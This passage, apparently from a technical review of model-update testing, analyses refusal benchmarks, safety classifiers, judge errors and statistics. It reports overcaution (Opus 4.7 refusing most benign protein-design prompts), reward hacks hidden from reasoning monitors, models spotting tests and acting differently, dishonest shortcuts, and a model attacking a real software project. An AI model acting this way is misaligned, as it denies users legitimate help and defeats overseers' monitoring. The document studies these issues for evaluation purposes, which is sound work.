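| After SAVeR², without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| After SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1% |
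| After STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| After SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |

Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced false refusals by more than half and safety by about 3 points. Sun and colleagues fairly describe this as the best balance among the methods they compared, but the model still refused harmless requests nearly five times as often as it did before the training. It refused 39% of the harmless requests in the hardest of the three test sets, even though the harmless training examples came from the same source as that set.

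The good reasoning score may not come from the version with 22.3% false refusals. The safety scores published with it match those of the version trained without harmless examples, which refused 47.7% of harmless requests. Anyone quoting these results should check that the reasoning, safety and refusal figures come from the same version.

### Adding or replacing a classifier

A safety classifier can change what users receive without altering the model's weights, so its effect is easier to isolate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If the filters added 19 refusals and removed none, the 95% interval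 runs from about 0.23 to 0.59 points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Most users would hardly notice an increase of 0.38 percentage points, but that figure is an average over general traffic, and the increase could be much larger for specialists. Suppose 1% of conversations touch on subjects the filters screen closely. If all the new refusals fell within that 1%, they would affect 38% of those conversations. A vaccine laboratory therefore can't estimate its own risk from the published figure and needs to test the kinds of prompts it uses.

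The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The second combines the probe with a separate classifier that reads the user's request and the model's answer together. The paper compares four generations of classifier and calls the last one's refusal rate "acceptable".

The refusal rates in that comparison come from the first week after each system went into service. They reflect real use, but each system handled different conversations. A news story about a virus, or a group of people trying to break the new filter, could raise the rate in one week but not another. Live refusal rates also mix false refusals with correct ones. Running every classifier on the same stored conversations would remove the first problem, and having people review the refused conversations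 would address the second.

### A penalty on written reasoning

An alignment change can also alter the evidence that testers rely on. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Developers often look for reward hacking in the model's written reasoning, where the model may state that it plans to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied, by accident, to that reasoning.

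Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect from a small run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

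These percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as counts. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned about 89. A 26% increase gives 126 hacks at the end, of which it mentioned about 80. Unmentioned hacks would then have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% figure therefore describes how often the model used certain words, not a fall in the number of hacks it admitted to. This calculation assumes that the 26% increase applies to the same hacks as the two shares, which the quoted passage doesn't establish.

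In a comparable control run, Google computed the penalty without the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the most likely cause, although a single pair of small runs can't show how much the result would vary if Google repeated the training.

Searching the two versions' reasoning for signs of cheating would have shown a large improvement, even though cheating had become more common. Tests of refusals can go wrong in the same way. If an update changes the phrases a model uses to decline, a program that searches for the old phrases will count fewer refusals. Testers should check that their detection method works equally well on both versions before they trust a comparison.

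### Three releases of Claude Opus

Customers usually can't isolate one part of the alignment layer, so they have to compare complete releases. *RefusalBench* is the most detailed published example for biological research. Its 141 prompts form 47 groups of three, each applying the same task to three different proteins. In one group, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names EGFR, a human protein. The borderline version names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version names a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents.

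In May 2026, the researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, at a temperature of 0.7 and with the same short system prompt. The models included three successive versions of Claude Opus.

| Share of runs refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

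Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. With Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled. Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused, fell by 65%.

To check whether the change was larger than chance would produce, the researchers applied McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction, to 703 matched pairs of runs. Opus 4.7 refused in 112 pairs where Opus 4.6 had answered, and the reverse happened once. But the five runs of each prompt aren't independent evidence about how the update affects other prompts.

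We can redo the test with one result per prompt. *RefusalBench* also reports the outcome of a majority vote over the five runs, by which 23 prompts became refusals and none stopped being refused. The exact McNemar test gives

$$p = 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.0000002,$$

so the conclusion survives easily. The uncertainty about the size of the change grows, however. Treating all the runs as independent gives a rise of 15.8 points in the overall refusal rate, with a 95% interval of about ±2.7 points. Counting by prompt gives a rise of 16.3 points and an interval of ±6.1. For the benign prompts alone, 21 of 47 became refusals, a rise of 45 points with an interval from about 30 to 59.

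Even the prompts aren't fully independent, because those for the same kind of task follow similar templates. Of the eight kinds of task, seven had at least one new refusal and none had a reversal. In the eighth, the Claude models already refused every prompt. If we count each kind of task as one piece of evidence, which is very cautious, seven changes in the same direction give a $p$ of 0.016. This still suggests a real change.

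The comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 can stand in for a same-version baseline. Only six of 703 matched pairs (under 1%) differed, three in each direction, so ordinary variation between runs can't have been large for either version. Between 4.6 and 4.7, 16% of pairs differed. Most of the affected prompts must have flipped in nearly every run, because 23 prompts with five runs each could produce at most 115 flips towards refusal, and the whole set had 112.

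One sentence in the discussion section of *RefusalBench* describes the prompts behind all 23 new refusals as benign. The detailed results show that 21 were benign and two were borderline. The difference is small, but refusing a borderline prompt is less clearly a mistake.

### What the fall in Youden's J means

Every Opus version refused all the dual-use prompts, so J here equals one minus the benign refusal rate. Its drop from 0.667 to 0.234 therefore comes entirely from more refusals of benign prompts and gives no separate evidence that Opus 4.7 is worse at recognising danger.

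The test also could not have shown an improvement on dangerous requests, because the older versions had already reached 100%. *RefusalBench* concludes that the tightening did not improve detection of these requests, which is true of the prompts it tested. But a perfect score on 47 dual-use prompts is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6% on similar ones. Opus 4.7 might have reduced that failure rate, or become better at resisting disguised requests, which *RefusalBench* doesn't test.

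The choice of dangerous prompts also affects J. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research on dangerous targets, and some scientists would say that a good assistant should help with them. *RefusalBench* therefore includes a second set of 15 prompts that openly seek to make something more harmful. Opus scores the same with either set because all three versions refused every prompt in both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 0.132 with the dual-use set, which suggests it barely distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones, but 0.922 with the openly harmful set, which places it among the best models tested. A developer who changed the reference set between releases could produce an apparent regression, or hide a real one, without changing the model.

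### Weights or filters

*RefusalBench* can't establish which part of the system caused the extra refusals, because the researchers reached Claude through Anthropic's public service, which combines the model's own behaviour with any filters around it. They attribute the refusals to the "access path" as a whole and say that separating the parts would take a different experiment.

Several details nevertheless suggest that a filter played a large part. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 32.3% and 33.3% of benign runs, and Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same majority result on all 141 prompts. A shared filter would explain this agreement, since separately trained models would probably differ on some prompts. All the Claude refusals on the 15 openly harmful prompts also returned a marker for filtered content instead of a written reply.

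In *RefusalBench*, 99.8% of 2,223 refusals by Claude models have the same reason code, "safety policy". The researchers take this as a sign of a few standard templates, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears because some of the uniformity may come from the coding. Under their recording rules, a filtered response receives that code automatically, without going to the judges.

The researchers also tested the system prompt by itself. They sent 36 of the prompts to five models under four framings: no system prompt, a careful researcher's persona, a statement that the user was a credentialed scientist, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The refusal rates of the three models from other developers varied by 27 to 87 percentage points across the framings, mostly because of the instruction to refuse. The two Claude models' rates varied by at most 6.7 points, and both models refused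 every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four framings.

On the benign prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ranged from 42% to 62%, so the system prompt had some influence there. For harder requests, a laboratory couldn't have restored the lost answers by explaining in the system prompt who its users were. That fits a filter that the system prompt barely affects, although a firmly trained model could behave the same way.

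Because the researchers ran all three versions in the same month, changes to the service over time are unlikely to explain the difference. However, Anthropic's guarantee for a model ID covers the weights but not the filters, so the Opus 4.5 they tested in May 2026 may have had different filters from the one customers first used. The results show what a laboratory would have experienced by switching models that month, not how each model behaved at launch.

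### Four model families, two generations

Opus 4.7 became more restrictive on biology, but updates can also make models less restrictive. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* compared an older and a newer model from each of four families that accept images as well as text. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 726 prompts intended to draw out harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Every model received the same prompts, and human raters scored the responses, producing 82,256 ratings. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that produced harmful content.

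| Older and newer model | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 6.7%, 27.4% | 4.3%, 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 3%, about 19% | under 3%, about 20% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 72%, 50% | 63%, 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 36%, 35% | 32%, 34% |

By these figures, attacks became much more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against Pixtral, while their success against Qwen stayed about the same. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which probably explains part of the increase in attack success.

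The size of the changes is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives an overall increase of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude, but the rates in the table imply increases of about 21 and at least 16 percentage points. The summary also reports GPT as becoming slightly safer on text-only prompts, but the rates show a sixfold increase in successful attacks. Readers can safely conclude only that the overall rates for GPT and Claude rose, since both sets of figures show this.

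A change of raters is another possible explanation. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so a stricter second group could make every newer model look worse. This can't account for the whole pattern, because the rates for Pixtral fell and those for Qwen hardly moved. The researchers also collected only one response to each prompt from each model. With 726 prompts, chance is very unlikely to explain a rise as large as GPT's, but without a same-version baseline, we can't tell whether an individual prompt flipped because the model changed or by chance.

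Together with *RefusalBench*, these results show why a single label such as "stricter" or "looser" can mislead. Claude became more willing to answer hostile prompts between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but less willing to help with protein design between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. These findings don't conflict, because they cover different models, years and subjects. A bank can infer very little from either comparison about how the next update will affect answers to questions on money laundering.

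### Stability within model families

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found more continuity. It audited 21 open models by running them directly rather than through a developer's service, so the results reflect the weights alone. In tests with hate speech and harmless text about the same social groups, over-refusal rose only from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% throughout. Over-refusal also stayed low across successive Qwen models.

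Opus 4.5 and 4.6 fit this pattern, but Opus 4.7 doesn't. One possible reason is that post-training tends to carry over from one generation to the next, while a developer can replace a filter at any time. But the audit included only a few generations of each family, and the differences between families were not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.07 and 0.14), so past stability is a poor reason to skip testing a new release.

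The audit also found almost no correlation across models between over-refusal and harmful compliance ($r=-0.032$). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both errors (0.80% and 0.16%), while Airavata-7B had high rates of both (40.7% and 11.7%).

Moving the threshold of a single filter reduces one error and increases the other, but this comparison is across developers, who also start with models that differ in how well they recognise harm. Those differences can hide the trade-off. With only 21 models, the estimated correlation is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. A tester who sees over-refusal rise after an update therefore has to measure under-refusal rather than assume it has fallen.

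### Predicting which prompts will regress

Testing would take less work if developers could predict which prompts an update will break. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs in six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Some signs come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much less likely the old model's answer is under the new model.

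Each sign's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen regression above a randomly chosen question that didn't regress. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On a general knowledge test, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on questions the old model had answered correctly. A developer can't pick those questions out of live traffic without knowing the right answers, and on all questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

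The best sign varied with the type of task and, even within one type, with the update. Confidence was the strongest sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Combining several of these comparisons rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model, which repairs some regressions but gives up some of the new model's improvements. On a programming test, one of their three examples, the method caught five of 17 regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two examples showed no clear net gain. Sheng and Lu also chose the warning sign after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose it in advance.

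Regressions may be hard to predict partly because some are just noise. Sheng and Lu ran each question once per version at temperature zero. When Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, an update Sheng and Lu also tested, about a quarter of the changes flagged by single runs didn't hold up over repeated runs. No warning sign can reliably predict a flip that wouldn't happen again, so using repeated runs to filter out such flips might make the remaining regressions easier to predict.

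These experiments measured only correct answers. Refusals may follow more regular patterns. Before running any model, *RefusalBench* ranked the eight kinds of task by how directly someone could use the output. The Claude models' refusal rates on benign prompts followed that ranking closely, from 10% for predicting a protein's structure to 100% for making a protein more stable.

The ranking was less helpful for finding the new refusals in Opus 4.7. Enzyme design ranked near the top, but the Claude models already refused most of those prompts, and only two of the eight benign ones changed. The largest changes came in the middle of the ranking, where eight of nine benign prompts about designing binding proteins and five of six about designing entirely new proteins became refusals. Based on this pattern, a laboratory could concentrate additional test prompts on tasks similar to those the system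 already refuses. It would still need to rerun the prompts it depends on, because two of the five benign prompts about structure prediction, the task with the lowest refusal rate, also became refusals.

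## Errors in the judges that label outputs

Every flip rate and failure rate depends on the judge that labels the outputs, and a judge's mistakes can look exactly like instability in the system. In Kadadekar's batching study, for example, only 17 of 63 apparent refusal flips were real.

### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

The simplest judge is a program that counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing LLM applications, describes two alternatives: a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, and a general-purpose LLM with written instructions for labelling.

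*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 refusal phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. People identified 94 refusals. The list caught 53 and missed 41, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, and it wrongly flagged about four other responses. It would therefore put the refusal rate at about 28%, compared with 47% from the human labels.

A model trained to label refusals did much better. It caught 87 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 other responses, which gives a refusal rate of 50%. That is close to the human figure partly because the missed refusals offset some of the wrongly flagged responses. One label in ten was still wrong, and in a prompt-by-prompt comparison each wrong label can create a false flip or hide a real one.

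### Model judges and panels

General-purpose LLMs vary widely in accuracy as judges. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), one matched the agreed human label on 95 of 100 responses. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a much smaller judge often mistook cautious answers for refusals. Three people reviewed 500 responses it had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 136 (27%). They reviewed only responses with that label, so the check doesn't show how many real refusals the judge missed.

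A model judge's verdict can also depend on how testers word the policy it applies. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked four small commercial models whether records of agents' actions were safe. They then reworded the safety policy, and three people confirmed that its meaning had not changed. They also ran each judge three times on the original wording to get a baseline for how often verdicts changed without any rewording. The rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. Moving an exception to a different place in the policy had the largest effect on three of the four judges.

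The judges' verdicts depended on the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess changes when only the policy's wording changed. Testers who rewrite a judge's instructions between releases should therefore treat it as a new judge until they have checked it.

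A panel of judges can reduce errors by majority vote. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of outputs, the majority is wrong on 0.7%. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes. If all three count a cautious answer as a refusal, the majority label will be wrong, and their agreement will make it look more reliable than it is.

### Human raters

Researchers usually check automatic judges against human labels, but people also disagree with each other. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 90% to 95% of responses. The difficult cases included responses that asked for clarification and responses that stated a limitation and then offered partial help.

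Annotators disagree most often about partial refusals, such as when a chatbot withholds a dose but explains how doctors calculate it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had two annotators sort responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliant answers. They agreed on 97% of refusals, 79% of compliant answers and only 49% of partial refusals. Because plain refusals made up 86% of the sample, an overall agreement figure would hide most of the disagreement over partial refusals.

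### Correcting an observed rate

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the rate it reports. Let $f$ be the true failure rate and $r$ the share of outputs the judge flags as failures. The judge's sensitivity, $S_e$, is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, $S_p$, is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves alone. The flags consist of real failures and false alarms:

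$$r = S_e f + (1-S_p)(1-f).$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{r+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J for the judge, and if J is 0, no correction can fix the results.

Rare failures are especially hard to measure with a judge. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers about drug doses are dangerous, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

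| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Acceptable answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **1,094** | **98,906** | **100,000** |

The judge flags 1.09% of answers as dangerous, about 11 times the true rate of 0.1%, and 91% of its flags are false alarms. If an update doubled the number of dangerous answers, the flagged share would rise only to 1.19%. It would rise by the same amount if the judge's false-positive rate went from 1% to 1.1% with no change in the number of dangerous answers.

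The formula recovers the true 0.1% exactly, but only if the testers know the judge's error rates exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes the uncertainty in those rates:

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-f)^2\dfrac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0}+f^2\dfrac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}}{(S_e+S_p-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs in the test, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of acceptable and failed outputs that people labelled to check the judge. When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. If people had checked 1,000 acceptable answers, the 95% interval for the dosing example would be roughly 0.1% ± 0.7 percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ± 0.1 points would take about 80,000 human labels, nearly as many as there are answers in the test.

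Having people read the 1,094 flagged answers would identify the 95 dangerous ones with much less work than finding the five that the judge missed. Even if people read 3,000 unflagged answers and found nothing wrong, there could still be about 100 dangerous answers among the rest, by the rule of three. Testers can instead estimate sensitivity by running the judge on a collection of known failures. With 300 of them, they could measure a sensitivity of 95% to within about 2.5 points, provided the collection resembles the failures that occur in use.

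### Errors that differ between versions

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both versions will usually understate the change between them. Mistakes that differ between versions are more dangerous because they can create a change that didn't happen or reverse the direction of a real one. For a judge with false-positive rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$, the bias in the reported failure rate is

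$$\text{bias} = \alpha(1-f)-\beta f,$$

and the error in the reported change is the new version's bias minus the old version's.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found such an error when comparing follow-up prompts rather than versions. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that didn't exist. The follow-ups either asked the model to reconsider or put pressure on it, and an automatic judge counted unsupported claims. The judge's overall $F_1$ score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt.

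The difference mattered in one comparison, where telling a model it surely knew the answer raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points according to the judge's labels. The increase was only 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 7.8, when a second LLM relabelled the same responses. Two other comparisons kept their direction under the second LLM's labels. Crayton's reference labels also came from an LLM, so the results show that the judges disagree but not which one is right. The false-positive rates are also imprecise, because the highest is based on only 21 responses.

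Correcting for a judge's errors can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Applying the same correction to both models widened the false gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

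Lee and colleagues showed that a shared correction works if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler's example doesn't meet that condition, and a safety update could also break it by changing how a model words its refusals. Testers therefore need human labels for outputs from both versions. Crayton calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between false-positive rates of around 20% to 30% requires 292 acceptable outputs from each side of the comparison.

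### Twelve judges and one release test

The choice of judge can also decide whether an update passes a release test. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes a test that runs the old and new versions on a frozen test set, a collection of prompts that stays the same for every version. A judge chosen in advance labels the outputs, and an exact paired test compares the two versions. The result determines whether to release the update, block it or escalate it for review. Each test also produces an audit card that records the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how sensitive the result is to the choice of statistical test, and how the labels compare with human ones.

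Han and colleagues tried this on 10 pairs of models with 12 single-judge policies. The test rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. The number of policies that led to a rejection ranged from 0 of 12 for one pair to 11 of 12 for another. Other paired tests gave the same decision as the exact test in 95 of 96 comparisons.

Part of that range must reflect real differences between the updates, and the judges agreed completely on any pair with no blocks. But no pair had blocks from all 12 judges. If every rejection counted as a block, each pair contributed at most 11 of the 56, so at least six of the ten pairs had blocks from some judges but not all. A developer could therefore have changed the decision on most of these updates by choosing a different judge.

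The statistical test mattered less than the judge because every test starts from the judge's paired counts. If one judge finds 15 newly broken prompts and 5 newly fixed ones, the exact McNemar test gives a $p$ of 0.04, but if another judge finds 9 and 8 in the same outputs, the test gives a $p$ of 1.

Five people also labelled 300 cases in a blinded audit. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.823. The audit showed that some judges were stable but uninformative. A judge that labels almost everything safe would be one example, since it would return the same decision every time and never block anything. If the 300 cases were spread evenly, each pair of models had only 30. Thirty cases are enough to expose a poor judge but probably too few to establish which updates should have been blocked.

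### A judge that seemed to change within a month

Another problem with commercial judges is that the provider may change them between tests. Liu (2026) reports an apparent example in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. An agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, and GPT-4o compared its responses with a baseline. When a response won, the agent became more likely to use that strategy again. Liu then measured how much practice on one kind of task changed the agent's preferences on another.

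In May 2026 this measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs and never fell below 0.74. In June, with the same dated GPT-4o snapshot, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu calls a silent model update the "only plausible explanation".

The exact zeros make a technical fault more likely. The measure can be zero only if two sets of strategy weights match perfectly. Even a judge with entirely new preferences would have returned some wins and losses, and because the agent chose its strategies at random, the weights would be extremely unlikely to match perfectly eight times. A fault that stopped the weights from updating, such as failed requests or replies the program couldn't read, would produce exact zeros every time. In a separate accuracy check, Liu excluded another set of GPT-4o zeros as a data artefact.

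The intermediary service may also have affected the results. The May and June requests both went through one called api2d. On 27 June, Liu reran the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned in all ten runs. Liu's explanation would require OpenAI to have changed the snapshot and then changed it back, or to have served different models under one name. Liu calls the DMXAPI rerun an official replication in one place but says in another that no official replication was attempted.

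These facts fit a fault in the June setup better than a silent update, but they don't rule out an update. Public documentation rarely settles such questions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed 13 providers' documentation and found that none of it let outsiders fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system in service. Testers can make faults easier to spot by saving the judge's raw replies, any error messages and the model name returned with each reply.

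### Keeping a judge fixed

Testers can most reliably keep a model judge fixed by running an open model on their own hardware, with the same weights, instructions and settings each time. With a commercial judge, they can store the outputs and have the judge label both versions' outputs in one session, in random order and without version names. Any change in the judge since the last release then affects both versions' labels.

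Continuous monitoring needs a different check because new outputs arrive every day. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a collection of outputs that people have already labelled. The current judge rescores the set at regular intervals. The set never changes, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones means the judge has changed.

Li looked for such a shift by repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, and this raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap has shifted. Each bet uses only earlier data, and if the judge hasn't changed, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average. The method raises an alarm when the money passes a threshold, which is set so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%.

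To test this, Li replaced one Gemini judge with another partway through a stream of scores. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 trials, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only four trials. On a second dataset, which consisted of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 trials with the larger anchor set.

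An anchor set can miss some of a judge's errors because its outputs come from older versions. The judge could score those outputs as before while mislabeling outputs in the new version's style. Testers still need people to label some new outputs after each update, and Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically in case the human standard changes.

### Models that suspect a test

Even perfect labels describe only what a model did during the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its results may poorly predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

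Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion, and 40 passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. Counting the runs in which the model mentions a test may understate how often it suspects one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from an AI policy institute, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

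A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always change its behaviour or improve it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

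One newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, did respond to a general statement. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model took a forbidden or dishonest shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

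Differences in how often models say they are being tested can distort comparisons between versions. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test in July 2026, UK AISI (2026) replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model thinks this.

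Developers can measure the effect by running each version with and without cues that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has published only part of what this comparison needs. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's reviewers linked a choice by the model to an internal belief that it was in a test. But the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

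## Monitoring live services from outside

Customers of a commercial model can't inspect its weights or filters, so they can only send it the same prompts over time and compare the answers. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this way. The share of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. On a US medical exam, its accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

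The study also included a same-version baseline for one task, an opinion survey. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* replied that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so both seemed to be guessing. The study had also counted June's programs as failures when GPT-4 put extra text around the code. Chen and colleagues later removed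 that text, and the share of June programs that passed rose from 10% to 70%, compared with 52% for March.

The critics were right about the code, but it is less clear whether they were right about the prime test. The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised set with equal numbers of primes and composites, on which a version that always answered "prime" would score 50%. However, the critics used composites with no factor below 30, which make up only about 5% of the composites in the study's range. The March version may have recognised the easier composites, those with small factors, and guessed at the rest. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

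Either way, a program that relied on the March behaviour could have stopped working in June. Those two versions had different dates in their names, so users could tell them apart. To detect an unannounced change, testers need a method that is cheap enough to run repeatedly and sensitive enough to pick up small differences.

### Comparing distributions of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same system. The test has four steps:

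1. The tester sends the same prompts several times to a trusted reference and to the live endpoint, with the same settings.
2. A program scores the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. It averages these scores for pairs within the reference set ($\bar s_{PP}$), pairs within the endpoint's set ($\bar s_{QQ}$) and pairs with one answer from each ($\bar s_{PQ}$).
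4. It calculates the distance between the two sets, then shuffles the answers between them many times to see how often chance alone gives a distance as large.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$D = \bar s_{PP} + \bar s_{QQ} - 2\bar s_{PQ}.$$

Suppose every answer is "yes" or "no", and two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If 80% of the reference's answers and 50% of the endpoint's are "yes", two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two endpoint answers with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer with probability 0.5. The distance is $0.68+0.5-2(0.5)=0.18$. It would be 0 if "yes" were equally likely from both.

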